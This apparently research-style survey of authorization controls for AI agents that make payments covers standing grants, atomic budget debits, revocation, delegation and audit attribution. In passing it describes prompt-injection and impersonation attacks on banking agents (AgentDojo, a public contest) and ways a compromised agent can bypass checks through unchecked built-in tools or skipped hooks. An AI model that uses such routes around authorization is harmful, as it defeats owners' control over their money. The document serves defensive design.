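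The built-in rules also have a gap in how they handle denials. A rule with a list of scopes matches only when every requested scope is on the list. This works for approvals, since a rule that approves two scopes can safely approve a request for one of them. But a rule that denies `email:delete` would not match a request for both `email:delete` and `calendar:read`, because `calendar:read` is not on its list. The request would then go on to the approval rules and the consent screen. A deny rule should match if any requested scope is on its list.

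*Policies & Approval* describes a safer order of checks for TAP, human.tech's proxy, which checks individual web requests. TAP first looks for address patterns that require human approval, then for patterns that approve automatically, and then applies rules about request methods. If nothing matches, it asks a human. A temporary grant cannot override a pattern that requires approval. The strictest of these rules ask a human rather than refusing the request, though TAP separately limits which hosts each credential can reach.

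However, TAP's order of checks does not protect every restriction. TAP checks the method rules after the automatic address patterns, so a rule that requires approval for every DELETE request has no effect on an address that one of those patterns covers. The final default also depends on the workspace's mode. In "autonomous" mode, TAP approves every request made with a credential that has no policy of its own.

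Kumar issued a successor to the March version of DAAP four days before it was due to expire on 3 September 2026. The successor, *OAuth Profile for Delegated AI Agent Authorization* (Kumar, 2026), leaves policy engines out of the core protocol and so drops the evaluation order. An automated decision may still deny a request, narrow it or escalate it, but it must not replace the user's authenticated approval unless, under a separate model, the access belongs to something other than a person. Kumar explains that treating a policy engine's decision as the user's consent would let the party that requests authority approve its own request.

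The new draft therefore rules out automatic approval at the consent screen. It leaves checks on individual actions to other specifications, so it doesn't exclude a grant like G-17, provided the owner has already approved the assistant's access. Some software may still use the old order, since the March draft listed the policy engine and both external connections as implemented in Kumar's server, Grantex.

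### Why the check belongs outside the agent

A permission check in the program around the model stops a model that has misread its instructions. But an agent that can run commands and edit files may be able to change that program's settings, and an attacker who takes over the process also controls its permission prompts. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) therefore moves the decision to a gateway in a separate trust domain, a machine for which the agent has no credentials. The agent can send calls to the gateway but cannot read or edit the policy.

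The gateway also checks which person is behind each call. Every user message carries a timestamp, a single-use number and a signature made with that user's secret key. By default, the timestamp must be within 300 seconds of the current time. Each tool call must cite the latest verified message in its session. Text in a document that falsely claims to come from the owner won't have the owner's valid signature. The gateway then checks the user's role, the arguments of the call and the rate limits, in that order.

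This design relies on a recent message from a person, but G-17 exists so that payments can go out without one. The firm would therefore have to give its invoice system its own identity and key, which aiAuthZ permits.

Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios, running each scenario five times per model and counting an attempt if any run produced a dangerous call. Among the 14 models that completed all eight scenarios, the share of scenarios refused ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive model refused only half. With the gateway in place, no dangerous call succeeded for any model. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows from the set-up, because the caller was never the owner and the policy reserved the dangerous tools for owners. The wide variation between models is a more useful finding, since a firm that relies on refusals gets different protection each time it changes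 models.

In another experiment, Kodathala compared the full design with two reduced versions on nine documented types of agent failure. The full design blocked all nine. A version that checked arguments but not the user's identity blocked four, and a version with only delegation tokens blocked none. In the five cases that only the full design blocked, attackers posed as the owner to use a tool that the owner is allowed to use. Kodathala wrote both reduced versions in the style of published systems, so the comparison tests the components rather than those systems.

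The test closest to G-17 used the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents under prompt injection, with a policy that allowed payments only to known payees. Across two models, Kodathala's gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker. But neither model had completed an attack in 20 trials without a defence, so the gateway had no successful attacks to prevent. It also blocked one legitimate first payment to a new payee, and the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 100% to 80% for both models. The gateway can only allow or deny a call. A procedure that could also ask the owner would have asked about the new payee.

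The security argument for running the check on a separate machine is sound, but none of these experiments measures the benefit. Kodathala notes that any deterministic check with the same list of payees would have blocked the same calls in AgentDojo, and did not directly compare the separate check with one inside the agent's process.

### Five requirements for the check

Uchibeke (2026), in *Before the Tool Call*, sets out what a check before each action should guarantee. It takes three inputs: the tool call with its context, a signed "passport" that lists the agent's capabilities and limits, and a policy. It returns a decision and a log entry, and it should have five properties:

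- **Determinism:** the same inputs always produce the same decision, so no language model takes part in it.
- **Completeness:** every valid set of inputs produces a decision.
- **Fail closed:** an invalid passport or an unavailable policy leads to a denial.
- **No bypass:** the call cannot run unless the decision is "allow".
- **Signed log:** every decision produces a signed entry.

G-17 can satisfy the first property only if the clock and the month's running total count as inputs. A deterministic decision can still be wrong. Shaw's system evaluates each request with two separately written engines and makes no decision if they disagree. To test this safeguard, Shaw introduced 350 small errors into the engines and the code they share, one at a time. Of the 343 faulty versions that loaded, 228 (66%) made the engines disagree on at least one test case. Another 86 passed every test, though some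 of those changes may have had no effect. An error in shared code can make both engines return the same wrong decision.

The specification includes a third outcome, "escalate", for calls that need a human, but Uchibeke's reference software doesn't implement it yet. The guarantee against bypass holds only if the agent framework calls the check before every tool call. A cloud service makes the decision, but the hook that waits for the answer runs inside the framework, so an attacker who controls the framework can skip it. Uchibeke assumes that the framework always calls the check and does not claim to have proved it.

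Whether a system fails closed often depends on how it is configured. By default, Shaw's system lets a call go ahead and raises an alert when it has no usable decision, even for roles whose policy is supposed to be enforced. An operator has to change that setting for the system to block calls during an outage.

Uchibeke, who founded the company behind the passport system, tested it in a public contest with a $5,000 prize. Participants tried to persuade an AI banking agent to make unauthorised transfers, and the system made 4,437 decisions in 1,151 sessions. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed any recipient and high amounts, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded, compared with none of 879 on the hardest level.

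The policy on the hardest level gave the agent no capabilities and a limit of $0, so any correct check would have refused every transfer. The result does show that persuading the model was not enough to get around the check, which is evidence for the fourth property. But it shows little about a policy that permits some payments, as G-17 does. The contest's three intermediate levels would be more informative, but Uchibeke gives no success rates for them. Participants also chose their own levels and mostly relied on persuasion, so the contest did little to test the framework against technical attacks.

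Uchibeke, Kodathala and Shaw all measured how fast their checks run. Uchibeke's cloud service took a median of 53 milliseconds per decision, excluding the network trip from the client. Kodathala reports at most 0.03 milliseconds, apparently for the policy engine alone. Shaw measured complete requests on one laptop, including the entry in the audit log, with medians from 39.5 to 91.8 milliseconds depending on where the enforcement point was. All of these times are much shorter than a call to a language model, which took between 1.1 and 12.5 seconds in Kodathala's tests.

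### Actions that avoid the check or change after it

A server check governs only actions that pass through an enforcement point. When Kodathala connected two agent programs to the gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on, the model used those tools and never called the gateway. In a test of *CONTINUITY* (2026), a design for combining several security controls, its developers opened an unchecked path and the action took effect at once, although every cryptographic check on the normal path still worked.

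Kodathala offers three remedies. The weakest is a program that inspects the agent's configuration and reports built-in tools that overlap with the gateway's. A stronger one puts the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest keeps all passwords and keys on the gateway, which uses them only after it has allowed a call.

An enforcement point must also send the decision point all the information its rules need. Shaw placed four kinds of enforcement point in front of one decision point: a wrapper in the agent's code, a gateway for MCP tools, a network proxy and a hook in a coding agent. When the gateway, proxy or hook could carry a test case, its decision matched the wrapper's in all 1,865 comparisons per run. But the tests could not send 1,188 of 1,540 cases (77%) through the hook, mostly because of how Shaw had configured the test software. The hook also failed on some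 unusual arguments before it contacted the decision point, and under the default setting this failure did not stop the call.

Missing information can silently disable a rule. If a call reaches Shaw's decision point without a destination, a rule that permits only certain destinations counts as "not applicable", and the call can go ahead. If D-3 worked that way, an enforcement point that left out the account number would disable it. The procedure above therefore returns DENY when a deny rule lacks a field it needs.

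The action must also go out exactly as the server checked it. If the decision point checks a normalised call but the enforcement point forwards the agent's original text, the payment service may interpret that text differently. The enforcement point should forward the normalised version. *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026), a design for approving actions in a web browser, stores the recipient and amount that the user approved, compares them with the outgoing request at the last moment, and stops the action if they differ.

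*Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) instead ties each approval to a single-use permit that is valid only for the exact normalised action. For the Marlow Hosting invoice, the permit would cover 140.00 EUR to supplier S-022, and the payment service would reject any other amount. The service rechecks the permit just before it acts, in case the policy has changed.

Using up the permit and making the payment have to succeed or fail together. Otherwise, a crash between the two could leave a used permit and no payment, or a payment and a permit that still works. A firm can link two changes to its own database this way, but not a transfer at an outside bank. The bank itself would have to accept the permit and make sure a repeated request doesn't cause a second payment.

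## How are spending limits, expiry and withdrawal enforced across many actions?

The decision point can check G-17's limit of €200 per payment from the call alone, but checking the monthly limit also requires knowing about earlier payments. Six payments of €190 would each pass the per-payment limit but total €1,140. To stop the sixth, the decision point needs a running total of what the firm has already paid that month, and the total must stay correct when several payments arrive at once.

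Suppose the firm has paid €900 under G-17 this month, leaving €100. The assistant proposes two €80 payments at the same moment, so two copies of the decision procedure run concurrently.

| Step | Payment A (€80) | Payment B (€80) | Stored total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | reads €900 | | €900 |
| 2 | | reads €900 | €900 |
| 3 | 900 + 80 = 980: ALLOW | | €900 |
| 4 | | 900 + 80 = 980: ALLOW | €900 |
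| 5 | pays and adds €80 | | €980 |
| 6 | | pays and adds €80 | €1,060 |

Each check was correct for the total it had read, yet the month's total ends at €1,060. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on the order in which the steps run. An agent can easily cause one by sending many calls at once, and an attacker who controls the agent can do so on purpose. Ten simultaneous payments of €80 would all pass the check and bring the month's total to €1,700. The €3,000 maximum that a compromised assistant could spend in the quarter therefore holds only if the server prevents such races.

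The remedy is an atomic debit, a single database operation that checks the remaining budget and reduces it, with no chance for another payment to get in between:

```sql
UPDATE budgets
SET remaining = remaining - 80
WHERE grant_id = 'G-17' AND month = '2027-02'
  AND remaining >= 80;
```

The database applies one of the two updates first, which leaves €20. The second update then changes nothing because too little money is left, so G-17 doesn't cover that payment and the system asks the owner.

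The March version of DAAP requires an atomic debit of this kind. It also lets the server write the remaining budget into the agent's token, but Kumar treats that figure as advisory because it dates from when the server issued the token. The payments platform Dakota similarly warns in *Get a mandate's remaining budget (BETA)* that looking up the remaining budget doesn't reserve any of it, so another payment can use it up before the caller acts.

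### What the total has to include

DAAP sets one budget for the whole grant, with no monthly reset, so the firm would have to arrange a new budget each month. If the limit resets each calendar month, as in G-17, the assistant could spend €1,000 late on 31 January and another €1,000 just after midnight. A rolling limit, such as €1,000 in any 30 days, would prevent that, but it is harder for the owner to follow.

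A firm may want several limits at once, such as €400 per payee and €1,000 overall. Dakota supports both kinds and warns that a program that reads only the per-payee limits could schedule payments beyond the overall limit. Dakota also counts scheduled payments before they go out, applying each to the period in which it falls due. A payment scheduled in February but due in March therefore counts toward March's limit.

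Changing a grant must not reset the total already spent under it. If the owner replaced one of the three suppliers on 20 February and the system treated the changed grant as a new one, the assistant would have another €1,000 to spend in the last eight days of the month. When a customer changes who an agent may pay, Dakota keeps counting earlier payments against the overall limits. It also rejects changes to the length of the period, because they would move past payments into different periods.

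Every server must also use the same running total. If two servers each keep their own copy, both can approve spending the last €100. *The Agent Action Decision Protocol (AADP)* (Saha, 2026), an Internet-Draft about decisions on individual agent actions, allows several servers to act as one decision point only if they can't reserve the same money independently. When an action draws on several budgets, the decision point must check them all before it reserves anything, and if one is too low, it must leave the others unchanged. Tools with different names can share a budget, so an agent can't get round a limit on `pay_invoice` by using `schedule_transfer`.

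### Reserve, act, report

An atomic debit reduces the budget before the payment happens, and the payment may then fail. If the server waited until afterwards to reduce the budget, the race would return. AADP handles this with two phases, separated by the action itself. For the €140 payment to Marlow Hosting, they work like this:

1. The enforcement point asks for a decision and sends the payee and the amount.
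2. The decision point checks the payment, reserves €140, records the intended payment in permanent storage and returns a numbered permit.
3. The enforcement point makes the payment.
4. The enforcement point reports the outcome as success, failure, timeout or not attempted, and the decision point records it alongside the permit.

The decision point must save its record before it returns the permit. If a machine crashes during the payment, the record shows a permit without a result, so the operator knows where to look. Saha forbids merging the phases into one call, because the decision point would then have to wait for an action that it doesn't control and that may never finish.

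If the enforcement point crashes after it receives the permit, the decision point cannot determine whether the money left the account, so it keeps the €140 reserved. Five permits for €200 each whose outcomes were never reported would block G-17 for the rest of the month, even if the firm had paid nothing. An attacker could cause this, and the bank would see no unusual activity because no payment would reach it.

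Saha's solution is to put a deadline, `execute_within`, in the permit. If the deadline passes without a report, the decision point must cancel the permit, release the reservation and record that it did so. Saha recommends a deadline for every permit that reserves money. Without one, the operator must document some other way to free the budget.

Automatically releasing reserved money at the deadline is risky for payments, and the draft doesn't address this. If the enforcement point paid the €140 and crashed before reporting it, the €140 would return to the budget at the deadline even though the firm had already spent it. The month's payments could then reach €1,140. It would be safer to check with the bank before releasing the reservation. The draft also doesn't specify what happens to the reservation after a reported failure or timeout. A definite failure should release it, but a timeout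 should leave it in place until someone finds out what happened.

AADP is an individual proposal, but it has working software. Tests of the reference implementation, onedoor, cover the release of unreported reservations. Developers have written five enforcement points for it. One of these, an experimental example, reports when it receives the permit instead of after the action, so its reports can't show whether the action succeeded. Saha acknowledges that this example breaks the protocol.

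### Retries and duplicate payments

If the network loses the permit for Marlow Hosting, the enforcement point will repeat its request, and a server that didn't recognize the repeat would reserve a second €140. Each AADP request therefore carries a unique identifier. When the decision point receives the same identifier again, it returns its original answer and reserves nothing more. Each permit covers one attempt, and the decision point rejects a second report on the same permit.

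These rules keep the budget correct, but a crash can still leave it unclear whether the bank made a transfer. Saha forbids the enforcement point from retrying the transfer unless it can establish that the first attempt had no effect. Otherwise, it must report a timeout and leave the bank or a person to resolve the matter.

Some payment services accept a key with each request and treat a second request with the same key as a repeat. Saha recommends deriving this key from the permit, so that a payment sent twice under one permit takes effect only once. This doesn't help if the assistant gets no confirmation and proposes the Marlow invoice again as a new call, because that call gets a new identifier, permit and key, and passes every check. The firm needs another deny rule, one that blocks a second payment to the same supplier for the same invoice number.

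### Actions that nobody can undo

A spending limit caps a loss but does not recover the money. The abstract of Saha's draft includes the rule that "an irreversible action is never executed autonomously". If that rule applied to every payment the firm can't reliably reverse, it would make G-17 impossible.

The detailed rules are narrower. AADP has four levels of autonomy: `observe` for reading, `auto` for actions that run automatically and must be reversible, `auto_capped` for automatic actions within a budget, and `confirm` for actions that need human approval. The rule on irreversible actions applies only to `auto`, where the decision point must ask a human if an action has no registered way to reverse it. G-17 belongs at `auto_capped`, where the draft requires a budget but doesn't mention reversibility.

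Two decision points could therefore treat G-17 differently, depending on whether their developers followed the abstract or the numbered rule. The firm can't resolve this by registering "ask for a refund" as the way to reverse a payment. Saha advises against calling an action reversible when the reversal depends on someone outside the operator's control, since the recipient may already have moved the money. The narrower rule seems reasonable for small payments to known suppliers, because the budget limits the loss. It would be a poor rule for deleting a firm's only copy of its accounts, because the deletion costs nothing and so would never exceed a budget.

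### Expiry and withdrawal

Suppose the owner withdraws G-17 at 10:00 one morning. The effect on each payment depends on how far it has got.

| Payment at 10:00 | Effect of the withdrawal |
| --- | --- |
| The assistant has not proposed it | The decision point finds no grant and asks the owner |
| It has a permit, but the bank has not received it | It can still go out until the permit's deadline, unless something checks again |
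| The assistant has scheduled it for later | It goes out unless the system checks again on the due date |
| The bank has made the transfer | None, so the owner has to ask for the money back |

AADP shortens the second stage with the `execute_within` deadline. If an enforcement point detects that a permit is no longer valid, it must not act and must report "not attempted". But the draft defines no message for withdrawing a single permit, so the enforcement point may not detect the withdrawal in time. A short deadline and a second check just before the payment reduce this risk.

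Expiry creates the same problem for scheduled payments. On 30 March 2027, the assistant could schedule a payment for 2 April, when G-17 will no longer be in force. If the system checked the grant only at scheduling, the payment would still go through, so the system should check again on the due date.

AADP also has a kill switch that no policy can override. The decision point checks it before any policy. When an action resumes after a person has approved it, the decision point evaluates it again, so a kill switch that someone turned on in the meantime still blocks it.

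Withdrawal takes longer to take effect when services keep copies of permissions. Under the March version of DAAP, an agent carries a signed token, and a service can verify the signature without contacting the issuing server. The signature remains valid after the user revokes the grant, so the service has to check with the server that the token hasn't been revoked. It may reuse the result for up to 300 seconds. If it checked at 09:59 and the user revoked the grant at 10:00, it could keep accepting the token until 10:04.

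The 300-second limit protects users only when a service checks online whether a token has been revoked. The March draft requires this check for payments, outgoing e-mail and changes to files, but not for less sensitive operations. Without the check, a revoked token can keep working until it expires, which at the recommended maximum lifetimes can take up to 8 hours for standard tasks and 24 hours for long-running background agents. Services may also accept a token for up to 300 seconds after its expiry time to allow for differences between clocks.

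Kumar recommends an online check every time an agent uses a token for a sensitive operation. But another rule in the same draft requires the server to return "not valid" if anyone submits the same token for checking twice. A service that followed both rules could accept each token only once, so the invoice assistant would need a new token for every payment. That would be safe but slow, and would tempt developers to reuse old results for the full 300 seconds.

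The August successor drops the 300-second limit on reusing answers to revocation checks. A service must check for revocation when its "risk model requires online state", so Kumar lets whoever runs the service decide how long it may take to notice a revocation. The new draft also recommends a separate 300-second maximum for recovering a lost reply when an agent renews its token.

G-17 avoids most of this delay because the decision point looks up the grant for every payment, but payments stop when the decision point is unreachable. AADP lets an enforcement point work from a stored list of permissions during an outage, but only for actions that need no budget, approval or other condition. Payments under G-17 don't qualify because the enforcement point would have no reliable spending total to check them against.

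### When an agent passes its authority on

An agent may give part of its task to another agent. The invoice assistant might use one helper to read invoices and another to pay them. DAAP's March version limits what it can pass on:

- The helper receives only permissions that the first agent has.
- The helper's token expires no later than the first agent's.
- Each transfer of authority adds one to a depth counter. The recommended default limit is 3, and no developer may set it above 10.

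When a user revokes a grant, the server must also revoke every grant that derives from it, at any depth, in one indivisible step. Otherwise a helper could keep working after its parent lost authority. Kumar recommends that the server's online answers reflect the change in less than a second. But a service that relies on an earlier answer can still accept the helper's token for up to five minutes.

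In the March draft, each budget belongs to one grant and each helper gets its own grant, but the draft doesn't specify whether a helper's payments reduce the first agent's budget. If they don't, an agent with €1,000 could create three helpers whose payments don't count against any budget. Every payment under G-17 should reduce the same €1,000, whichever agent makes it.

The August successor keeps the rules on permissions and expiry. It also requires each derived token to work only with the receiving agent's own cryptographic key, so another program that copies the token can't use it. But it now only recommends limiting the depth of delegation and revoking all derived tokens, and it drops the numbers 3 and 10. A user whose software follows the current version can't assume that withdrawing a grant also stops the helpers.

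### Limits that a bank enforces

In the UK, a bank can enforce such limits on the account itself. A variable recurring payment is a bank transfer made under a consent the customer gives once. The customer and a payment provider agree on a payee, a maximum for each payment, a maximum for a period such as a month, and possibly an end date. The customer then logs in to the bank and confirms these terms.

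For each later payment, the provider sends the bank an order that refers to the consent. The bank compares the order with the terms, adds the amount to what the provider has already taken in that period, and refuses the payment if it exceeds a limit. The customer doesn't need to log in again. If the customer cancels the consent, the bank refuses the next order.

These terms resemble G-17's, but here the bank keeps the running total. Because the bank also makes the payments, it can update the total and the account together, so a crash at the firm can't leave them inconsistent. A compromised assistant can't raise the limit by changing the firm's records. The bank must still prevent two simultaneous orders from using the same remaining amount. Like the decision point, it would not catch a forged invoice that is within the limits.

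The UK competition authority originally required the largest banks to support these payments only for moving money between a customer's own accounts. Paying suppliers this way depends on commercial agreements between banks and payment providers. If the firm gave a separate consent for each supplier, the bank would apply a limit to each one, but the firm's own decision point would still have to check the shared limit of €1,000.

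### Purchases while the buyer is absent

A recurring payment suits a known payee, but a shopping agent may not know the seller or the exact price when its user gives permission. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) covers this case. Google created AP2 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops login standards. According to The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*, Google published version 0.2 at the same time, adding support for payments made when the buyer is not present.

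AP2 records permission in signed files called mandates. An open mandate contains the buyer's conditions, and a closed mandate contains the details of one actual purchase. There is a pair for the goods, which the merchant checks, and a pair for the payment, which the payment companies check. One example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* is a request to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The purchase goes through these steps:

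1. The agent drafts the open mandates, with the shoes, the permitted shops and the maximum price.
2. The buyer reads them on a screen that no language model controls and approves them, for example with a fingerprint. The software behind that screen signs them and includes the agent's public key, so that only this agent can use them.
3. Days later the price drops. The agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
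4. The agent signs the closed mandates for this cart. Each contains a hash of the open mandate it relies on.
5. The buyer's wallet, or another company that holds the card details, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the mandates for the goods, and its payment processor checks those for the payment.
6. The merchant and the processor each return a signed receipt with a hash of the closed mandate.

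In AP2, if the merchant can't confirm that the cart meets the conditions, it can return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the final purchase. After a completed purchase, the files record what the buyer allowed, what the agent chose and whether the other parties accepted it, but who bears a loss is a separate legal question.

The conditions in AP2's *Payment Mandate* include an amount range, permitted payees, dates, a frequency and a total budget. A single mandate can't express G-17, because the budget doesn't reset each month, but the firm could issue a separate mandate each month.

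Spending limits also need clear units. AP2 defines the maximum payment as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives it as 100.50, which a program might read as about one dollar. The budget example is 1000.00, and the definition doesn't specify whether that means dollars or cents. If the buyer meant $1,000, a program that adds up payments in cents and compares the total with 1000.00 would stop the agent after $10. Reading a limit in cents as dollars would let the agent spend a hundred times what the buyer intended.

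Someone must also keep the running total, and AP2 does not firmly assign that job. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a shopping agent may not present an open mandate again unless it receives a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. This rule prevents double spending if the agent obeys it, but read literally, it also forbids the repeat payments that the frequency condition is meant to allow.

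AP2's *Security and Privacy Considerations* makes the part of the agent that contains the language model responsible for avoiding overlapping purchases, while payment companies "MAY" reject them. This is weak protection because a compromised agent might not obey the rule, and AP2 treats every language model as a potential attacker. AP2 also suggests a better arrangement, in which ordinary program code controls the agent's key and checks each closed mandate before signing it. But if the agent's provider runs that code, the payment companies have to trust the provider. A budget is safest when one payment company keeps the total and debits it atomically.

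At least one product, the AP2 mandate verifier Farigate, records budget and frequency conditions but doesn't yet enforce them. Its documentation lists enforcement as future work. If a buyer signed a budget of $1,000, Farigate would store that figure but wouldn't stop a payment that took total spending over it.

AP2 also defines no message for telling merchants and payment companies that a buyer has withdrawn a mandate, so an agent that kept a copy could use it until it expired. AP2 recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates, and that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows. Its sample mandate lasts one hour. That is too short for the shoes, whose price may take weeks to fall, but a longer mandate leaves more time for misuse.

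*Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards body BIAN, makes a similar criticism and promotes a competing design. Its complaint about withdrawal still applies, but its claim that an approved agent can spend any amount is out of date. It uses mandate names from an earlier version of AP2, and version 0.2 provides limits on the amount and the payee.

PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that merchants, card issuers and card networks don't routinely share what a buyer authorised an agent to do. A card issuer may therefore see an ordinary purchase of $180 and be unable to tell that the buyer had set a limit of $100. EMVCo, which manages the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for comment that would give these companies a way to obtain details of the buyer's authorisation.

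## How is an automatic approval traced to the grant behind it?

In June 2027 the design firm's accountant asks who approved the €140 payment to Marlow Hosting on 4 February. Nobody approved it manually that day, so the answer depends on attribution, which links the payment to a decision, the decision to a grant and its version, and the grant to the grantor.

| Link | In the Marlow case | What nobody can answer without it |
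| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment to decision | the bank transfer, to decision 8812 | Did this payment pass the check, or did it avoid the check? |
| Decision to grant and version | decision 8812, to G-17 version 1 | Did a person decide? If not, which rule allowed it, and with what limits? |
| Grant to grantor | G-17 version 1, to the owner | Whose authority did the payment carry? |

The grant's version is easy to leave out of the log. Suppose the owner raises G-17's limit per payment from €200 to €300 on 1 March to cover a €280 courier bill, and restores the old limit the next day. If the log contains only "G-17", the accountant will compare €280 with €200 and conclude that the system approved a payment over the limit. Omitting the version also helps a dishonest operator. As Saha points out, someone who loosens a policy, acts and then restores it leaves no trace if the server overwrites the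 policy and records only the outcome.

### From the payment to the decision

Tracing an approval requires an identifier that appears on both sides of the link. When decision logging is on, Open Policy Agent returns a `decision_id` with each answer and writes the same value to its log, according to its *Decision Logs*. Claude Code puts a `tool_use_id` on the events for a permission decision and for the tool's result. In AADP, the report on an action includes the number of the permit that allowed it.

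The bank doesn't automatically receive any of these identifiers. If the firm pays Lindqvist Paper €95 twice in one day and stores only amounts and times, nobody can match each transfer to its decision. Saha's *AADP* (2026), the September revision of the draft, forbids using the permit number as a key at the bank. A reviewer can instead find the transfer by recomputing the payment key that the enforcement point derived from the permit.

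The decision must also refer to the call that ran. In pliuz, an approval service for agents, a person can edit a call before approving it, and the edited version runs. The service therefore records who made the decision, along with a hash of the final arguments, according to pliuz's *Approvals, grants & routing*.

### Did a person decide?

An "allow" in a log may come from a person who read the request, from a standing grant, or from an earlier answer that the server returned again. If an agent accidentally reuses an old request identifier for a new action, the server may treat the action as a retry and return the old request's human approval. The log could then show human approval for an action that no person reviewed.

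pliuz gives calls that a standing grant covers the provenance `standing_grant`, which sets them apart in its log. Its developers contrast such a grant with an accidental replay, because the grant has a known grantor and end date and someone can revoke it. AADP has a separate verdict, `replay`, for a request that the decision point has already decided, and the enforcement point must not act on it again.

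Coding agents also label their decisions, but in less detail. OpenAI's Codex CLI records whether each decision came from `config` or `user` (Vaughan 2026, *Codex CLI OpenTelemetry Observability*). Anthropic's *Monitoring usage* defines six labels for Claude Code. The meaning of some labels depends on whether a person is working at the terminal or another program is running Claude Code through the Agent SDK or the non-interactive `-p` option.

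| Label | At the terminal | Run by another program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `config` | a setting, rule, mode or earlier session grant decided, or the prompt itself failed | similar, but some matches with a user's earlier choices get a `user_` label |
| `hook` | a hook decided | the same |
| `user_permanent` | the user has just chosen "don't ask again" | the user has just chosen it, or a later call matched the saved rule |
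| `user_temporary` | the user has just said yes once or for the session | the user has just said so, or a later call matched the session grant |
| `user_abort` | the user dismissed the prompt | the same, or someone interrupted the turn while the request was pending |
| `user_reject` | the user has just said no | the user has just said no, or the call matched a personal deny rule |

Suppose a developer chooses "don't ask again" for `npm test` and the agent then runs the tests 400 more times. At the terminal, Claude Code logs one `user_permanent` decision and 400 `config` decisions. Under the Agent SDK, it logs 401 `user_permanent` decisions. An auditor who counted each `user_permanent` decision as a human review would correctly count one review at the terminal, but would count 401 under the SDK, where there was also only one.

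The `config` label covers project settings, the user's own rules, the employer's managed policy, command-line flags, the permission mode, a grant from earlier in the session, and tools that are safe by nature. The event doesn't identify which of these applied, so a reviewer can't tell the employer's policy from an approval the developer gave by keypress last week. By default, the event also omits the call's arguments and replaces the name of a tool from a user-configured MCP server with `mcp_tool`. If the invoice assistant ran on Claude Code, the Marlow payment would appear as an accepted call to `mcp_tool` with the source `config`.

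A reviewer can recover some of this. An administrator can switch on detailed logging, which adds the tool's name and arguments, and Claude Code logs a separate event when the permission mode changes. An earlier `user_permanent` event for the same command makes it likely that a saved rule allowed the later calls, but another setting could have allowed them.

### Which rule allowed it?

Policy engines can do better because they evaluate each rule separately. Cedar returns a list of "determining policies" with every decision. When Cedar allows a request, the list contains every permit policy the request satisfied. For a denial, it contains the forbid policies the request satisfied, and it is empty if Cedar denied the request only because no policy permitted it. Cedar's Rust library returns the list as policy IDs, according to its documentation on Docs.rs. An ID doesn't identify a policy's version,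 so the firm has to record the version separately or give each version a new ID.

Cedar also returns the IDs of policies that it could not evaluate, and a log should include them. If the account number is missing, Cedar skips the fraud check, D-3, and G-17 allows the payment. A log with only the determining policies would show a routine approval under G-17, without showing that the fraud check never ran.

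Open Policy Agent logs the input, the result and the revision of each policy bundle, which identify the policy but not the rule. The log lists individual rules only if their author has given them IDs or labels. For G-17, the author could add the ID "G-17" and a label with the owner's name, so that one log entry covers the last two links of the chain. Open Policy Agent merges identical sets of labels, so if two grants have the same labels, their labels would appear only once. The list contains rules that the engine evaluated successfully, so if the engine stops once one rule has settled the answer, a second matching grant won't appear.

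XACML, an older policy language that the standards body OASIS defines in *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), has an optional feature of this kind. Under the wording Hal Lockhart (2016) quoted in a message to the XACML committee, a decision point that supports the feature must return, on request, every policy whose conditions were all met, even if that policy pointed to the opposite decision. For the Lindqvist invoice with the changed account number, the list would contain both D-3 and G-17, whereas Cedar would return only D-3. To find out why the payment failed, a reader would have to remove G-17 from the XACML list.

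Another problem with the XACML list is that its contents depend on how the engine works. In the original proposal, quoted in *Proposed functional enhancement* (2008), Lockhart warned that an optimised engine might leave out some applicable policies. In 2016 Lockhart suggested allowing extra entries instead, up to every policy in force, as long as the list omitted none that contributed. This wording would have accommodated existing products, which already used different methods. But a list of every policy in force doesn't identify the grant behind a particular payment.

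XACML handles versions well. A developer's question, *Xacml 3.0 Element PolicyIdentifierList Clarification*, quotes a requirement that each entry give the policy's exact version as well as its identifier. The format in the Agent Governance Protocol's *Record policy decision* has a reference to the decision and a list called `matched_rules`, but each rule in the list is plain text, so a bank that used the format would have to write the version into that text, as in "G-17 version 1".

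### What "passed" means in AADP

Every AADP verdict carries exactly one reason code. A permit that met all the checks gets the code `passed`, whether it came from G-17 or any other grant. The draft therefore also requires each log entry to identify the policy that produced it. The decision point must keep that policy as long as it keeps the entry. Saha recommends identifying the policy by a hash of its content.

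In the reference implementation, onedoor, the hash covers the whole set of policies, so an entry for the Marlow payment would show which rules were in force on 4 February, but not that G-17 matched. According to Saha, recording the hash in each entry adds about 0.02 milliseconds to a decision-and-report cycle of about 0.49 milliseconds, so the delay is no reason to leave it out.

When a decision point denies or escalates a request because a condition was not met, the September revision requires the entry to name the rule and the condition in structured form. It has no matching requirement for permits. That seems backwards for standing grants, because permits let money leave the account without a person looking.

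A reviewer can still identify the grant by rerunning the decision. This requires the original request, the stored policy, the time of the decision and the state it relied on, which for G-17 includes the €310 already paid that month. With all four, the reviewer would find that G-17 matched. If the log lacks the running total, the reviewer can't tell whether G-17 matched, because it would have allowed €140 at a total of €310 but not at €900. Naming the grant on each permit would be simpler, and reviewers could then rerun the decision to check the entry.

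### The missing rule in DAAP's log

The March version of DAAP has a more serious gap. Its log entries contain the agent, the access grant, the user, the developer, the action, its status and a timestamp, plus a free-form `metadata` field. Suppose that Amir reads the consent screen and lets a travel agent spend up to $500. For Beth, the developer has written an `auto_approve` rule, so the server issues the same access without showing Beth anything. When the agent later buys a flight for each of them, the two log entries have the same fields:

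| Field | Amir's flight | Beth's flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| `grantId` | Amir's access grant | Beth's access grant |
| `principalId` | Amir | Beth |
| `action` | `payment.initiated` | `payment.initiated` |
| `status` | `success` | `success` |
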